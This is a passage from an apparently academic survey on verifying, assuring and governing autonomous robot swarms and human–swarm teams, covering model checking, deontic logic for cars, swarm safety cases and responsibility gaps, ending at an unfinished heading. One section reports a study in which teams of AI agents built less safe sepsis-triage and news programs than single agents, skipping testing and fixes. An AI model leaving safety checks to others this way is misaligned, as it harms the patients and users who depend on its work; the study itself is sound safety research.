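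A probabilistic model checker, which calculates how likely an outcome is, then found that human 1 never fell but human 2 fell with a probability of 0.71875. The robot always moved first to a far corner, before it could detect that anyone was in danger, and from there the hole blocked its way to human 2. The engine looks only one action ahead, so it cannot reject a harmless move that later leaves it with no good options. The conditional property remained true because it applies only when a safe path exists. An operator who heard only that the system had been "formally verified" would probably not expect one of the two people to fall nearly three-quarters of the time.

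### When nobody agrees on the right answer

Both proofs take the ranking of harms as given. For many dilemmas, people do not agree on a ranking, so nobody can prove that a program gives the correct answer. Dennis and Fisher give the example of the trolley problem, in which someone can divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five.

A common response is to ask the people affected to approve the program's values and priorities, and to treat a program that implements them as correct by construction. Dennis and Fisher reject this because of a mistake they made. They programmed a smart home with the doctrine of double effect, which forbids using a bad effect as the means to a good one. They assigned a value of −1 to having the lights on, because it uses electricity, and a value of 10 to people being safe. If there was a fire at night, the home was supposed to turn on the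 lights and start an evacuation, for a net benefit of 9.

The system did not evacuate the building. It counts one thing as a cause of another if the second would not have happened without the first. Nobody could see to leave without the lights, and the lights used electricity, which the model listed as a slightly bad effect. The system therefore treated a bad effect as the means to a good one, which the doctrine of double effect forbids. Each entry in the model looked reasonable, and a resident could easily have approved them all. The researchers who built the system could not at first agree on a solution. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating the use of electricity as a further consequence of the lights being on, rather than a means to the evacuation.

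They propose proving two kinds of property. The first is that the program follows its ethical theory correctly, which usually means that it always picks the least bad option according to that theory. In *Formal Verification of Ethical Properties in Multiagent Systems*, Mermet derives properties of this kind from an ethical rule that orders conflicting moral rules. The second is that the program gives the right answer in scenarios where people agree on what that is. For example, the smart home should always evacuate in a fire, day or night. The smart home passes the first kind of check but fails the second.

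Scenarios can therefore test a program's values without settling every dilemma. In the earthquake search, the owners may never agree whether a drone should inspect the house or the school, but they could agree that it must not ignore both, and check that it doesn't. Dennis and Fisher also suggest that a system that learns its users' values could repeat such checks while in service and flag values that conflict with standard ethics. However, the method depends on somebody thinking of the right scenarios, and it doesn't cover the contested cases between them.

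### Stating a vehicle's duties in deontic logic

Temporal logic can express what a vehicle will do, but not what it ought to do. In *Algorithmic Ethics*, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021) distinguish four claims: a car *will* change lanes, it *can*, it *sees to it that* it does, and it *ought* to. The operator □ cannot represent "ought" because □*p* implies *p*. Every car would then do whatever it ought to do, and the logic could not describe a car that violates a duty.

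Deontic logic, the logic of obligation, has a separate operator for duties. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas use Horty's version, which also covers the duties of groups. One action dominates another if it is at least as good whatever the other agents do and better in at least one case. An action is optimal if no other action dominates it. A car ought to see to it that *A* is true if every optimal action guarantees *A*.

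For example, suppose a merging car can yield, which is worth 5 whatever the other car does, or push in, which is worth 4 if the other car brakes and −100 if it does not. Yielding is the only optimal action and guarantees that there is no collision, so the car has a duty to ensure there is none. If pushing in were worth 6 when the other car brakes, neither action would be better in every case. Both would then be optimal, and a possible gain of 1 unit would have removed the duty. Checking a car's duties can reveal this kind of flaw in the values its designers chose.

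Shea-Blymyer and Abbas tested the logic on Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of rules for self-driving cars proposed by Intel's Mobileye division. One rule is that right of way is given, not taken. Their first formula gave each car a duty not to proceed unless the others give way. For a car that is sliding on a wet road and cannot stop, this implies a duty to make the others give way, which is unreasonable. They replaced this formula with a duty to ensure that if the car has not been granted right of way, it does not proceed. But "if not granted, then does not proceed" is true in the same cases as "is granted or does not proceed", so the same inference still seems to apply to the sliding car.

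The rule also needs an addition, because traffic stops if every car waits to be given right of way. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas add a duty for the group to grant right of way to one of its members. No single car has this duty, so engineers still need a protocol that determines which car goes.

They also found a gap in how the rules treat groups. Under the proposal, a car is responsible only for avoiding its own accidents with other cars. If it brakes repeatedly and two cars behind it collide as a result, it is not responsible for that collision. In the logic, failing to refrain from something one could have refrained from is the same as doing it, so the proposal permits a car to facilitate accidents between other cars.

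Finally, they built a model checker for duties and applied it to a published controller for joining and leaving a motorway. Earlier work had shown that no collisions occur if every car uses this controller. The check showed that a single car has no duty to ensure that it never collides, except after it has safely given up trying to enter. In this logic, a car ought to ensure only what it can guarantee, and it cannot guarantee that a reckless driver won't hit it. Avoiding collisions is a task for the group, but a weaker duty, not to cause a collision deliberately, can still apply to each car alone.

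When the researchers added a second car to the model and gave yielding a high value, the car acquired a duty to avoid a collision at the next step. When they made not yielding an optimal action, this duty disappeared and the car had permission to drive aggressively. Under the settings for polite driving, however, an ambulance could lose its permission to leave the motorway early. A car may not fulfil a duty it has in this sense, so engineers must check separately what the car does.

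### Why groups are harder to check

If each of *n* agents can be in *k* states, the group can be in up to *k*ⁿ states. With 10 states per drone and a checker that examines a million states per second, the search takes:

| Drones | States | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,000 | 0.001 seconds |
| 10 | 10 billion | 2.8 hours |
| 20 | 10²⁰ | About 3 million years |

If the drones are identical and it does not matter which one is in which state, the checker only needs to count how many are in each state. Twenty drones with 10 states each then have about 10 million combinations, which take 10 seconds to check. Some checkers store large sets of states as compact diagrams instead of listing them.

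Even these methods cover only one swarm size at a time. Parameterised model checking treats the number of agents as unknown and tries to prove a property for every size. One approach is to look for a cutoff, a size such that if the property holds for all swarms up to that size, it also holds for all larger ones.

Suppose drones share a charging pad and may land only when it is empty. The property to prove is that two drones never occupy the pad at once. If checking and landing are separate steps, two drones can both see an empty pad and then both land. A model needs at least two drones to reveal this violation. Two is also the cutoff, meaning that checking two drones is enough to cover any larger swarm. If two drones can land together in a larger swarm, they can still do so after the engineer removes all the others, because removing drones never makes an empty pad occupied. If checking and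 landing are a single step, the two-drone model has no violation, so a swarm of 5,000 has none either.

Checking a small model is not enough for every property. Suppose each drone flies for 30 minutes and charges for 10, so it needs the pad a quarter of the time. Four drones can take turns, but with five, one eventually has to wait and runs out of power. The property "no drone runs out of power" can therefore hold for every swarm of up to four and fail for all larger ones. An engineer must prove that a cutoff exists before relying on it, and no algorithm can decide, for every kind of agent, whether one exists. The difficult properties are those that depend on majorities, distances or limited resources, and they include many ethical properties of swarms, such as fair coverage of a town.

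### A model of people and drones in a disaster

*Engineering Responsible And Explainable Models In Human-Agent Collectives* (2023) models a fixed group that includes people. Two teams share a disaster area. The first has two drones, two "bronze" commanders who watch the video and can take manual control, a "silver" commander who sets tasks, and a planning program. The second has one of each. Counting the environment as an agent, the model has 11 agents.

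An engineer gives each possible consequence a whole-number value, which is negative if it involves harm. The model then applies one of two principles. The utilitarian principle permits the actions whose consequences have the highest value, and the do-no-harm principle permits only actions whose consequences are not negative. In one dilemma, a drone with seconds of battery left can crash into a football stadium or climb and hit a small passenger aircraft. If both consequences are negative, the do-no-harm principle permits neither action, even though the drone cannot stay in the air. In another dilemma, a drone has been out of contact with its server for a long time. Under the utilitarian model, waiting longer is too risky, and the preferred action is for the drone to crash and damage only itself.

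Other formulae concern authority. A bronze commander can take manual control unless the drone is in an emergency manoeuvre or low on battery. When one drone loses contact, the silver commander must order its teammate to stop in the next step. If a failing drone can reach only the team's hangar or a public car park, it must ask the silver commander before crashing into the hangar. If the commander refuses, it crashes into the car park. A check can confirm that the drone follows this rule, but the rule lets a team protect its own equipment by putting the public at risk.

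MCMAS, a model checker designed for systems with several agents, checked 31 formulae over about 7 × 10³⁸ reachable states in 9.5 seconds, which is a strong result for scale. If the 11 agents were equally complex, each would have about 3,400 states. One counterexample showed the silver commander refusing permission to crash into the hangar, which violated a formula that required permission. Because the commander can legitimately refuse, the formula may be at fault, and the engineer has to decide whether it is.

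The model's assumptions limit what the result means for a real rescue. Every action has one consequence, with a value fixed in advance. Agents can observe one another's actions instantly, but in practice nobody can see what a drone is doing once it has lost contact. The commanders are also programs, so the model does not cover a human who is tired or looking at another screen. The engineer judges by inspection whether a dilemma has been resolved well, and the method has not yet been tried with real operators. The article also cites early tools by Kouvaros and Lomuscio for groups of any size, and later work on groups that agents can join and leave, but its own result applies only to these 11 agents.

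### What a proof leaves out

The main objection to all this work is that a proof covers only the model, and the real vehicle may behave differently. Fisher (2015) wrote that verifying the decision-making agent establishes "not what system does, but what it tries to do". An aircraft that tries to land in an empty field can still hit people if its camera is wrong, its controls fail or the wind changes.

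Perception is the weakest point because engineers often cannot specify what counts as correct. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), a report from a workshop of verification and robotics specialists, therefore calls for new specification languages for computer vision. It also warns that earlier verification results can become invalid if a vehicle operates outside the assumed conditions.

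Supporters of formal methods reply that engineers can write down the assumptions and check them while the vehicle is running. In an assumption–guarantee specification, each component guarantees a result if certain conditions hold. The landing program might guarantee the least harmful choice if the camera detects every person within 100 metres. A runtime monitor is a separate program that checks for violations of these conditions and can trigger a warning or a fallback.

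The workshop report describes a test of this approach on a robot arm designed to grasp space debris. Engineers formalised 20 requirements, proved some properties in advance, and monitored others in simulation and on a physical test rig. The monitors detected faults the engineers had deliberately introduced. They also exposed cases where the system appeared to meet a requirement in simulation but ran into the limits of the hardware.

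This is a good reply for conditions that a monitor can measure independently, such as battery level, radio contact or the distance between two vehicles. It is much weaker for the camera, because a monitor that uses the same images will miss the same people. A second sensor helps only if at least one of the two still works in smoke or darkness. A warning must also leave enough time for a safe response, and an aircraft two seconds from the ground may not have that time. Monitors also cannot detect that the designers ranked harms badly.

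The proof is still useful when an assumption fails. If a verified aircraft lands on people, investigators can largely rule out a faulty comparison between plans and examine the aircraft's beliefs and available plans. Engineers can also concentrate testing on the parts the proof does not cover.

Proofs about groups rely on additional assumptions that no single vehicle can check. The charging schedule for four drones fails as soon as a fifth joins, but a drone behind a concrete wall may detect only two others and not know that the fifth has joined. A monitor checking these assumptions would need reports from the whole swarm, and the radio failures that make the swarm hard to manage would also cut off those reports.

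## Assurance when group behaviour cannot be designed directly

Engineers who cannot prove that a swarm is safe still have to decide whether to let it operate among people. They can use evidence from simulations, trials and reviews to argue that a claim about the system deserves confidence. This combination of evidence and argument is called assurance. For a swarm, the claim must cover emergent behaviour, which engineers do not program directly.

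### Why a swarm of tested robots can still fail

Bjerknes and Winfield's *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems* studies ten small wheeled robots that travel as a group towards an infrared beacon. Each robot can sense whether the beacon's light reaches it but not where the light comes from, so no robot can find the beacon alone. Robots in the light keep slightly further from their neighbours than robots in shadow, and this difference moves the group towards the beacon. The method needs at least five robots, so testing one robot reveals almost nothing about whether the group will arrive.

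Testing robots singly also gives a misleading picture of which faults matter. Bjerknes and Winfield caused failures deliberately and measured how long the swarm took to leave the failed robots behind:

| Fault | Average time |
|---|---|
| None (time to move the same distance) | 328 seconds |
| One robot completely dead | 387 seconds |
| Two robots completely dead | 453 seconds |
| One robot with dead motors that still signals | 879 seconds |
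| Two robots with dead motors that still signal | 1,279 seconds, but the swarm reached the beacon in only six of ten runs |

A robot that fails completely is just an obstacle, but one that loses only its motors keeps signalling, so its neighbours stay close to it and it holds the group back.

Adding robots makes this worse. A larger swarm moves more slowly and has further to go to get clear, so the time it needs grows in proportion to its size. If the swarm doubles, twice as many robots can fail in twice the time, and the expected number of failures roughly quadruples. The researchers assume that a swarm can cope with motor failures in 10% of its members, a number that only doubles. If each robot runs for 8 hours on average before failing, their model gives:

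| Robots | Time to get clear | Expected failures in that time | Failures it can cope with | Chance of coping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 minutes | 0.3 | 1 | 97% |
| 20 | 29 minutes | 1.2 | 2 | 89% |
| 40 | 59 minutes | 4.6 | 4 | 51% |

These figures are rough, because the 8 hours comes from other robots and the 10% comes from trials with only ten robots. They are still evidence against the common assumption that a swarm becomes more robust as it grows.

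Centrally planned groups can also fail at the group level. In December 2024, several drones in a light show in Orlando, Florida, went out of control and one seriously injured a child, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report*. The trade site DroneXL (2025) reported that several of the 500 drones had not received their flight-path files and that the show's position was misaligned by 7 degrees. Inspecting each drone's hardware would not have revealed either problem.

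### The six stages of AERoS

Current safety standards for service and industrial robots cover individual robots but not hazards that emerge at the level of the swarm, as Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *AERoS*, point out. They adapted a process for assuring machine-learning components into one for emergent behaviour:

| Stage | What enters | What the stage produces |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | A hazard analysis and descriptions of the site, the robots and the intended group behaviour | Safety requirements for the whole swarm |
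| 2. Requirements | The swarm's safety requirements | Measurable limits, checked by expert review and simulation |
| 3. Data | The measurable limits | Test environments, measures of success and a log of assumptions |
| 4. Behaviour design | The limits, test environments and measures | Rules for each robot that pass performance tests, and the reasons for choosing them |
| 5. Verification | The rules, the limits and test scenarios | Results for each limit |
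| 6. Deployment | The verified rules and the descriptions of the site and robots | Results of trials in realistic settings, and a log of expected gaps between testing and use |

At each stage, the team also writes an argument linking the evidence to a safety claim, and the six arguments together form the swarm's safety case. If the team finds a problem, it returns to an earlier stage, much as in CASA-RT, the method used for the bird-clearing swarm.

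The running example is a swarm that stores and fetches coats at events with 50 to 10,000 guests. Robots must stay below 0.25 metres per second within 3 metres of a guest. At any time, fewer than 10% of them may have been still for more than 10 seconds outside the delivery area. The swarm must have fewer than one collision a day above 0.5 metres per second when it has no faults, and fewer than two when it does. Because a large swarm will usually contain some faulty robots, there are also limits for particular faults, such as partial motor failure in half the swarm.

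The type of limit affects which test engineers choose. A faulty wheel is hard to describe in a formal model, so they would test it in simulation or with real robots. They can test the limit on standing still with a model checker, which calculates how likely robots are to stand still for too long.

Some of the limits are too fine to test in practice. One allows high-speed collisions to rise by less than 0.1% when a tenth of the robots lose communication. Even if the swarm had one such collision every day, a 0.1% increase would mean one extra collision in 1,000 days.

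### What the cloakroom tests found

The 2023 paper did not work through the whole process, but a later study carried out part of it. Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous Robotic Swarms*, used five robots in a room 3.7 metres square. The robots wandered at random for 200 seconds, looking for three carriers to take to a delivery area.

The researchers made "do not block the fire exit" measurable by marking a red zone of 85 by 185 centimetres at the exit, which no robot may enter. They surrounded it with a 50-centimetre amber margin that only one robot may enter at a time. They ran 1,000 trials in a simple simulation, ten in a detailed one that included physics, and five with real robots. They also built formal models from the simulation data and checked them with a model checker.

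The swarm broke the fire-exit requirement at every level:

| Average time out of 200 seconds | Detailed simulation | Real robots |
|---|---|---|
| A robot in the red zone | 46 seconds | 73 seconds |
| More than one robot in the amber zone | 11 seconds | 44 seconds |
| A single robot in the amber zone | 31 seconds | 80 seconds |

In the formal model built from the simple simulation, a robot was in the red zone for only 14 of 200 one-second steps, so the problem looked worse as the tests became more realistic. This could happen without a malfunction because the robots were following a random walk and could not recognise the exit. The researchers suggest marking the exit with a Bluetooth beacon that the robots would avoid, but they have not reported a retest.

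The swarm also broke the limit on standing still in the simple simulation. One stationary robot is 20% of a five-robot swarm, so a limit that lets some robots stand still in a large swarm allows none to in this one. The real-robot trials did not cover this requirement.

These negative results are strong evidence because one robot in the red zone is enough to refute the claim that none ever enters it. Even if all five real trials had passed without a violation, the chance of a violation in any one trial could still have been as high as 45%, at the usual 95% confidence level, since 0.55⁵ is about 0.05. A thousand simulations without a violation would lower that figure to 0.3%, but only for simulated robots.

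### From a safety checklist to ethical risk assessment

A blocked fire exit is an obvious hazard, but engineers may overlook others unless something prompts them to look. Hunt and Hauert (2020), in *A checklist for safe robot swarms*, proposed ten questions to answer before deployment. Four ask whether the use is ethical, whether it is legal, whether anyone can analyse failures afterwards, and whether users can prevent unwanted behaviour. The other six cover three types of harm, each for a single robot and for the swarm. Hunt and Hauert applied them to an imaginary swarm of 100 floating robots that light up to show pollution in a harbour:

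| | Single robot | Swarm |
|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | A seabird could eat it | The robots could gather in one place and damage boats |
| Harm from faulty behaviour | Its flickering light could worry people nearby | Pollution could go undetected |
| Security | Somebody could reprogram it | Somebody could plant fake pollutants |

Planting fake pollutants would mislead the swarm without altering any robot's program, so securing each robot would not prevent it.

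The checklist does not rank the risks or specify who should deal with them. In *On the ethical governance of swarm robotic systems in the real world*, Winfield, Swana and colleagues (2025) built on the checklist's questions with ethical risk assessment, which follows the British standard BS 8611. The standard extends risk assessment beyond physical injury to psychological, social and environmental harm. Designers and affected people list possible sources of harm for each robot and for the swarm, then rate each risk as high, medium or low and propose a mitigation.

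One of Winfield and colleagues' four fictional cases is a swarm of small courier robots that carry parcels and pastries around a neighbourhood. One hazard is that the robots gather on a road or at a hospital entrance. Winfield and colleagues rate collisions and obstructions as a medium risk. They recommend making the robots visible, audible and small enough to get around, and giving them control rules to stop them gathering.

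They place the assessment within a life cycle that runs from the first idea to recycling. With some invented details, the hospital entrance would pass through it like this:

1. **Consultation.** Residents, shops and the city council discuss the idea and can reject it.
2. **Risk assessment.** A mixed team identifies the blocked entrance as a hazard and adds a requirement, such as no more than two robots within 10 metres of the door.
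3. **Design and testing.** Engineers write a spacing rule and test it in simulation and with real robots. AERoS and formal proof belong here.
4. **Review.** Designers and stakeholders check the mitigation and look for new risks. They might find that the robots now wait in the ambulance bay.
5. **Operation.** Operators monitor the swarm and record data. A governance board with the power to require changes watches closely during a probationary period.
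6. **Investigation.** If the robots delay an ambulance, the operators may withdraw the whole swarm while an independent team finds out what happened, why, and how to prevent it. The board then returns to close monitoring.

BS 8611 defines risk by both frequency and severity, but Winfield and colleagues rate only the estimated likelihood. An entrance that the robots rarely block could therefore receive a low risk rating, even though a single blockage might lead to a death. Because the swarms are fictional, the cases provide no evidence about whether assessments or governance boards prevent accidents.

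### Teams of AI agents that leave safety to one another

Someone in this life cycle has to take responsibility for the behaviour of the whole group. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) found in *Aligning AI Teams* that teams of AI agents can neglect this job even when each agent would do it when working alone. Their experiments used software and consulting tasks, not vehicles.

For the software tasks, they compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight coders, all running the same model. They ran each arrangement about 30 times with each of five of Anthropic's Claude models. One task was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average.

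The agents could not meet both goals. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Treating only the 27 needed to reach 95% would cost (27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500)/100 = $1,445 per patient. The agents therefore had to choose how much safety to give up for lower costs. In another task they built a news recommender that had to trade views against misinformation. The table gives the number of percentage points by which the teams' programs were less safe than the single agents':

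| Model | Sepsis cases caught | Recommended articles free of misinformation |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 59 | 3 |
| Opus 4.7 | 36 | 17 |
| Opus 4.6 | 35 | 12 |
| Opus 4.1 | 5 | 15 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 14 |

Srinivasan and colleagues trace much of the difference to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Each coder was assigned one part of the program. The teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished program on real data, notice that it missed patients, and try to fix it.

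Across the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on the sepsis task. After the researchers adjusted for testing, noticing and fixing, the gap fell to 4 points, so these behaviours accounted for 84% of it. On the news task they accounted for only 16% of the gap, which was not statistically significant. Because the researchers observed these behaviours rather than assigning them, even the 84% does not prove that they caused the gap. Diffusion of responsibility is a good explanation for the sepsis result, but it leaves most of the news result unexplained.

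Group chats and mutual reviews did not reliably help. The best remedy had the manager write a safety document and made one coder the safety lead, responsible for the whole program and able to change any part of it. This raised the teams' safety score by 32 points on the sepsis task, more than enough to close the gap, and by 8.5 points on the news task, where the gap was 12.4. In ten consulting scenarios, teams of 11 or 12 agents running Opus 4.1 also wrote less ethical proposals than a single agent did, but an independent ethics lead closed that gap.

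A robot in a swarm could not easily act as safety lead, because it senses only its surroundings and has no authority over the other robots. An engineer could do so if given responsibility for the group's behaviour and permission to change any robot's rules. Nobody has tested this arrangement with the people who build swarms, but trying it would take little effort.

### When the size, members or surroundings change

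An assurance case can establish that a certain number of robots, with known hardware and software, met stated limits under stated conditions. Extending the claim to other conditions takes more evidence, and there is little for outdoor swarms. *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification* (Phillips, Tran and Bradley, 2026) surveyed 330 papers on controlling and verifying swarms. Only 8% included outdoor experiments, and only 1% involved flying more than three drones.

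Phillips and colleagues flew eight drones outdoors. Twice a second, each drone calculated a box containing every position it could reach in the next four seconds and broadcast it to the others. A drone stopped and hovered if its box overlapped with another's. When the researchers ordered all the drones to the same point, the system detected all 140 forced collisions, on average 3.2 seconds in advance.

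The drones did this although only about 60% of the expected messages arrived. The simulator used to prepare the flights had assumed perfect communication. Phillips and colleagues calculate that at least one of five messages gets through 99% of the time, since 1 − 0.4⁵ = 0.99. This assumes the losses are independent, but a building between two drones could block all five. The longest message delay also rose from just under 1 second in the first round of flights to 2.8 seconds in the second, most of the four seconds each box covers.

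Changing the size of a group can change which part of the system fails first. The researchers estimate that each drone's computer could check the boxes from nearly 4,000 drones, but that the radio network would become overloaded long before that. A successful test with eight drones is therefore poor evidence that a group of 80 would work.

New members can also invalidate old results, even if they look the same. In the first round of flights, two of the eight drones had much longer worst-case delays than the other six, despite identical hardware and software. Among the AI teams, replacing Sonnet 4.6 with Mythos Preview would have widened the safety gap on the sepsis task from 1 point to 59. Existing members also change as they wear out. *Anticipating Degradation* (2025) proposes fixing robots before their faults hinder the swarm, and in almost all its tests this worked at least as well as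 reacting to faults afterwards.

Future swarms may differ more from the ones in these studies. Hauert (2026), in *Designing Trustworthy Robot Swarms for Real-World Applications*, argues for moving from identical, simple robots to specialised ones that perceive more and communicate beyond their neighbours. Evidence about swarms of simple robots would then apply only partly to the new ones.

A runtime monitor could detect some of these changes, such as a rise in lost messages, but would probably miss others, such as event organisers putting a queue barrier beside the cloakroom's fire exit. The robots may then gather in new places, so somebody has to know that the tests assumed an open floor.

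## Human control and responsibility in human–swarm teams

In a *human–swarm team*, human operators and a swarm carry out a task together. The operators are often the first people who could notice that conditions no longer match those in which the swarm was tested. What they can see and change while supervising many drones determines how much harm they can prevent and affects whether it is fair to blame them afterwards.

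### What an operator can control

Suppose one operator supervises 50 drones searching a flooded town, and each drone sends an alert every five minutes. The operator receives ten alerts a minute and has six seconds for each. At this pace the operator cannot steer individual drones or study their video, but can set the goal, the search area and limits such as a minimum height over people. The operator can also specify which findings the drones must refer to a person. The drones choose their own routes and spacing.

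*Crisis Governance at the Joints* (Longo, 2026), a report on drone swarms in disaster response, proposes letting a swarm search, map and detect hazards by itself. People would decide on rescue priorities, acceptable risks to responders, privacy-sensitive uses and exceptional cases. The swarm's tasks are hard to separate completely from these decisions, because a swarm that chooses which streets to search first also influences who gets rescued first.

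Operators rarely see raw data. Their screens combine heat images, maps, predictions and confidence scores, and designers choose what stands out. Interpreting these displays can add to operators' workload. Some projects therefore estimate that workload from brain activity, heart rate or eye movements, and give the swarm more tasks when the operator seems overloaded. Longo warns that operators may not understand why control has shifted and may lose practice at handling difficult cases. Employers could also reuse this workload data to decide who gets promoted.

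### Meaningful human control

*Meaningful human control* is the requirement that people can understand, influence and answer for what an autonomous system does. Longo takes two conditions for it from the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci.

The first condition, *tracking*, is that the system responds to the relevant facts and to the reasons of the people responsible for it. In the earthquake search, drones fail to track the facts if they keep flying to the school after everyone has left, and they fail to track the commander's reasons if they continue with the old plan after the commander decides to put a hospital first.

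The second condition, *tracing*, requires at least one responsible person or institution to understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects it may have. For a swarm, this includes emergent behaviour. An officer does not understand the swarm well enough if they know that drones fly towards signs of life but not that this rule can leave the outlying streets unsearched.

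Neither condition requires a person to approve every movement, and approval alone does not satisfy either one. Longo cites Sterz and colleagues, who hold that effective oversight requires the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant information, self-control and fitting intentions. An operator with six seconds per alert can press "refuse" but has little information to base that decision on.

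### Responsibility gaps and the moral crumple zone

The philosopher Andreas Matthias described the *responsibility gap* in 2004: harm occurs, but nobody can rightly bear the blame for it. Longo describes how everyone involved in building and using a system can have a plausible excuse. The testers confirmed that it met its requirements, the managers relied on expert advice, and the operator points out that it acted autonomously. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci distinguish four gaps, illustrated here with a swarm that misses a survivor:

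| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Anyone who deserves blame | Everyone took reasonable care |
| Moral accountability | Anyone who can explain the decision to others | The operator cannot tell the family why the drones turned away |
| Public accountability | An explanation from public bodies to citizens | The fire service cannot explain how the swarm ranks streets |
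| Active responsibility | Anyone aware, able and motivated enough to prevent the harm | Nobody had the job of checking that the drones covered the whole town |

After an accident, blame often falls on the person nearest to the system. Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person's position the *moral crumple zone*. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the people inside, the operator absorbs the blame for a failure that many people helped to cause, which protects the manufacturer and the organisation. Requiring a human to approve each decision can make this worse if the human only has time to agree.

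### How a missed casualty becomes the operator's fault

Longo traces this process in remote triage, in which drones help to decide whom rescuers should treat first. The process starts with unreliable sensor data. In a 2023 study by Mösch and colleagues, heart-rate estimates from drones had an overall error of 14.3 beats per minute, and the method failed in a third of recordings. Motion, blood, dirt and skin tone all affected it. With an error of that size, a displayed rate of 110 could mean 96 or 124. At the same failure rate, about ten of 30 casualties in a disaster would have no reading. The method could fail more often in a real disaster, because researchers have mostly tested such systems on healthy volunteers with simulated injuries.

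With some invented details, a mistake could develop like this:

1. A drone finds a man beside a collapsed wall. Dust covers his face, and the heart-rate reading fails. The wind moves his jacket, and the program mistakes this for movement of his body.
2. The program assigns him to the category "can wait" with a confidence of 80%. The operator's screen shows the category and the score but not the failed reading.
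3. The operator has six seconds and approves the category.
4. Following the organisation's procedure, the system logs the category, the time and the operator's name. It does not log how uncertain the category was or what the operator could see.
5. The man dies. Investigators read the log and find that the operator approved the wrong category.

The engineers decided to hide the failed reading, and the organisation decided not to log it. Both decisions contributed more to the error than the operator's six seconds did, but the log contains only the operator's name. Investigators would have to reconstruct what the screen showed to discover that the operator had no good reason to refuse.

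Longo adds that as remote triage becomes routine, people may begin to treat "visible to the system" as "eligible for rescue". Casualties who are indoors or under debris could then drop out of the rescue plan and, eventually, out of the public account of the disaster.

Both the screen and the log need to be improved. If the log records only approvals, the operator remains unprotected even with a better screen, and a better log will not help the casualty if the screen still hides uncertainty. Longo therefore proposes screens that show uncertainty and the areas the drones cannot observe, procedures that record the reasons available at the time, and public reports that state what the system could not observe.

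### Giving each role its own duties

Longo also proposes that organisations write down in advance who is responsible for what, in proportion to each person's ability and authority:

| Role | Responsibility | How others can check |
|---|---|---|
| Interface engineers | Show uncertainty faithfully | Design reviews, tests and technical audits |
| Operator | Monitor the swarm, interpret its output and decide when to intervene | Mission logs and reviews after the mission |
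| Commander | Set the goals and acceptable risks, and authorise the mission | Authorisation records and debriefs |
| Organisation | Provide training, procedures and continuous evaluation | Governance boards and audits |

Reviews should distinguish incompetence or overload from culpable rule-breaking and from reasonable disagreement about the rules. In the triage example, the operator was overloaded, so punishment would be unfair, and the remedy is a better screen or fewer drones per operator. Longo also wants operators and affected communities to be able to challenge the system's priorities. An injured man beside a wall cannot challenge them in time, so residents would need a say before the swarm flies and a way to complain afterwards.

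These proposals come from a narrative review of literature that Longo selected for its relevance, and Longo calls the design implications working hypotheses. The proposal to show more uncertainty especially needs testing, because warnings take time to read. Longo cites triage experiments by Van den Bosch and colleagues (2025), which suggest that people stay more engaged and comply better with ethical requirements when a machine advises them or takes on delegated tasks than when it performs triage autonomously.

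### Whether the gaps are real

Some philosophers deny that there is a responsibility gap. Daniel Tigard argued in 2021 that the ways people hold one another responsible can adapt to new technology. Another reply is that anyone who releases a machine they cannot predict is responsible for taking that risk, like the owner of a dangerous dog. Longo points to Merel Ekelhof's study of military targeting, which found that no single person fully controlled the process even without autonomous weapons. Responsibility was therefore divided before drone swarms existed, and organisations already have ways to manage this.

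These replies work well against the claim that nobody can ever be responsible for what a swarm does, but they are less convincing when everyone has taken reasonable care. *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military* (Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro, 2026) treats emergent behaviour as a major difficulty in attributing responsibility. If no reasonable test would have revealed the behaviour, it is hard to blame anyone for missing it.

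Assigning roles in advance can close some responsibility gaps but not others. A fire service could make one officer responsible for coverage of the whole town and let that officer redirect any drone. An officer with the necessary information could then prevent neglect and would have a duty to explain it if it occurred. The appointment would not make the officer culpable for something that nobody could have known. Blaming the officer anyway would make them a moral crumple zone, a person who takes the blame for a failure they could not control. The service could still agree to compensate victims whether or not anyone was at fault. The remaining culpability gap would then resemble an ordinary accident, in which people are harmed but nobody deserves blame.

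### Measuring each person's share

When several people could have prevented a death, investigators may want to compare their responsibility. In 2004 the computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a way to calculate each person's degree of responsibility. If a person's choice contributed to the outcome, the degree is 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the smallest number of other choices that would have to change before that person's choice became decisive. Otherwise it is 0.

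Suppose a swarm will abandon a street unless at least two of its three supervisors object. All three stay silent, and a survivor there dies. No supervisor could have prevented this alone, but each could have if one colleague had also objected, so *k* is 1 and each supervisor's degree of responsibility is 1/2. If only one supervisor had objected, either of the other two could have saved the survivor by objecting too, so each of those two would have a degree of 1 and the objector would have a degree of 0. With nine silent supervisors and a rule that required five objections, each would have a degree of only 1/5.

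Chockler and Halpern calculate blame separately, as the degree of responsibility a person should have expected given their beliefs at the time. Suppose all three supervisors expected the others to stay silent, and their screens showed a 10% chance that anyone was in the street. Each then has a degree of blame of 0.1 × 1/2 = 0.05. With a 60% chance on the screens, it would be 0.6 × 1/2 = 0.3. An interface that understates a risk therefore lowers the operators' blame, which gives investigators a reason to examine its designers' role.

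The degrees need not add up to 1, so a court could not use them directly to divide compensation. The Shapley method, which one planner uses to share costs between merging cars, would give each of the three silent supervisors a third. Chockler and Halpern's measure assigns the same degree of responsibility to a supervisor whose job was to watch that street and one who was covering for a colleague. It also requires an agreed account of who could have changed what, which investigators might get from records of group decisions like those Caesar keeps.

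### The ten-drone attack near Bakhmut

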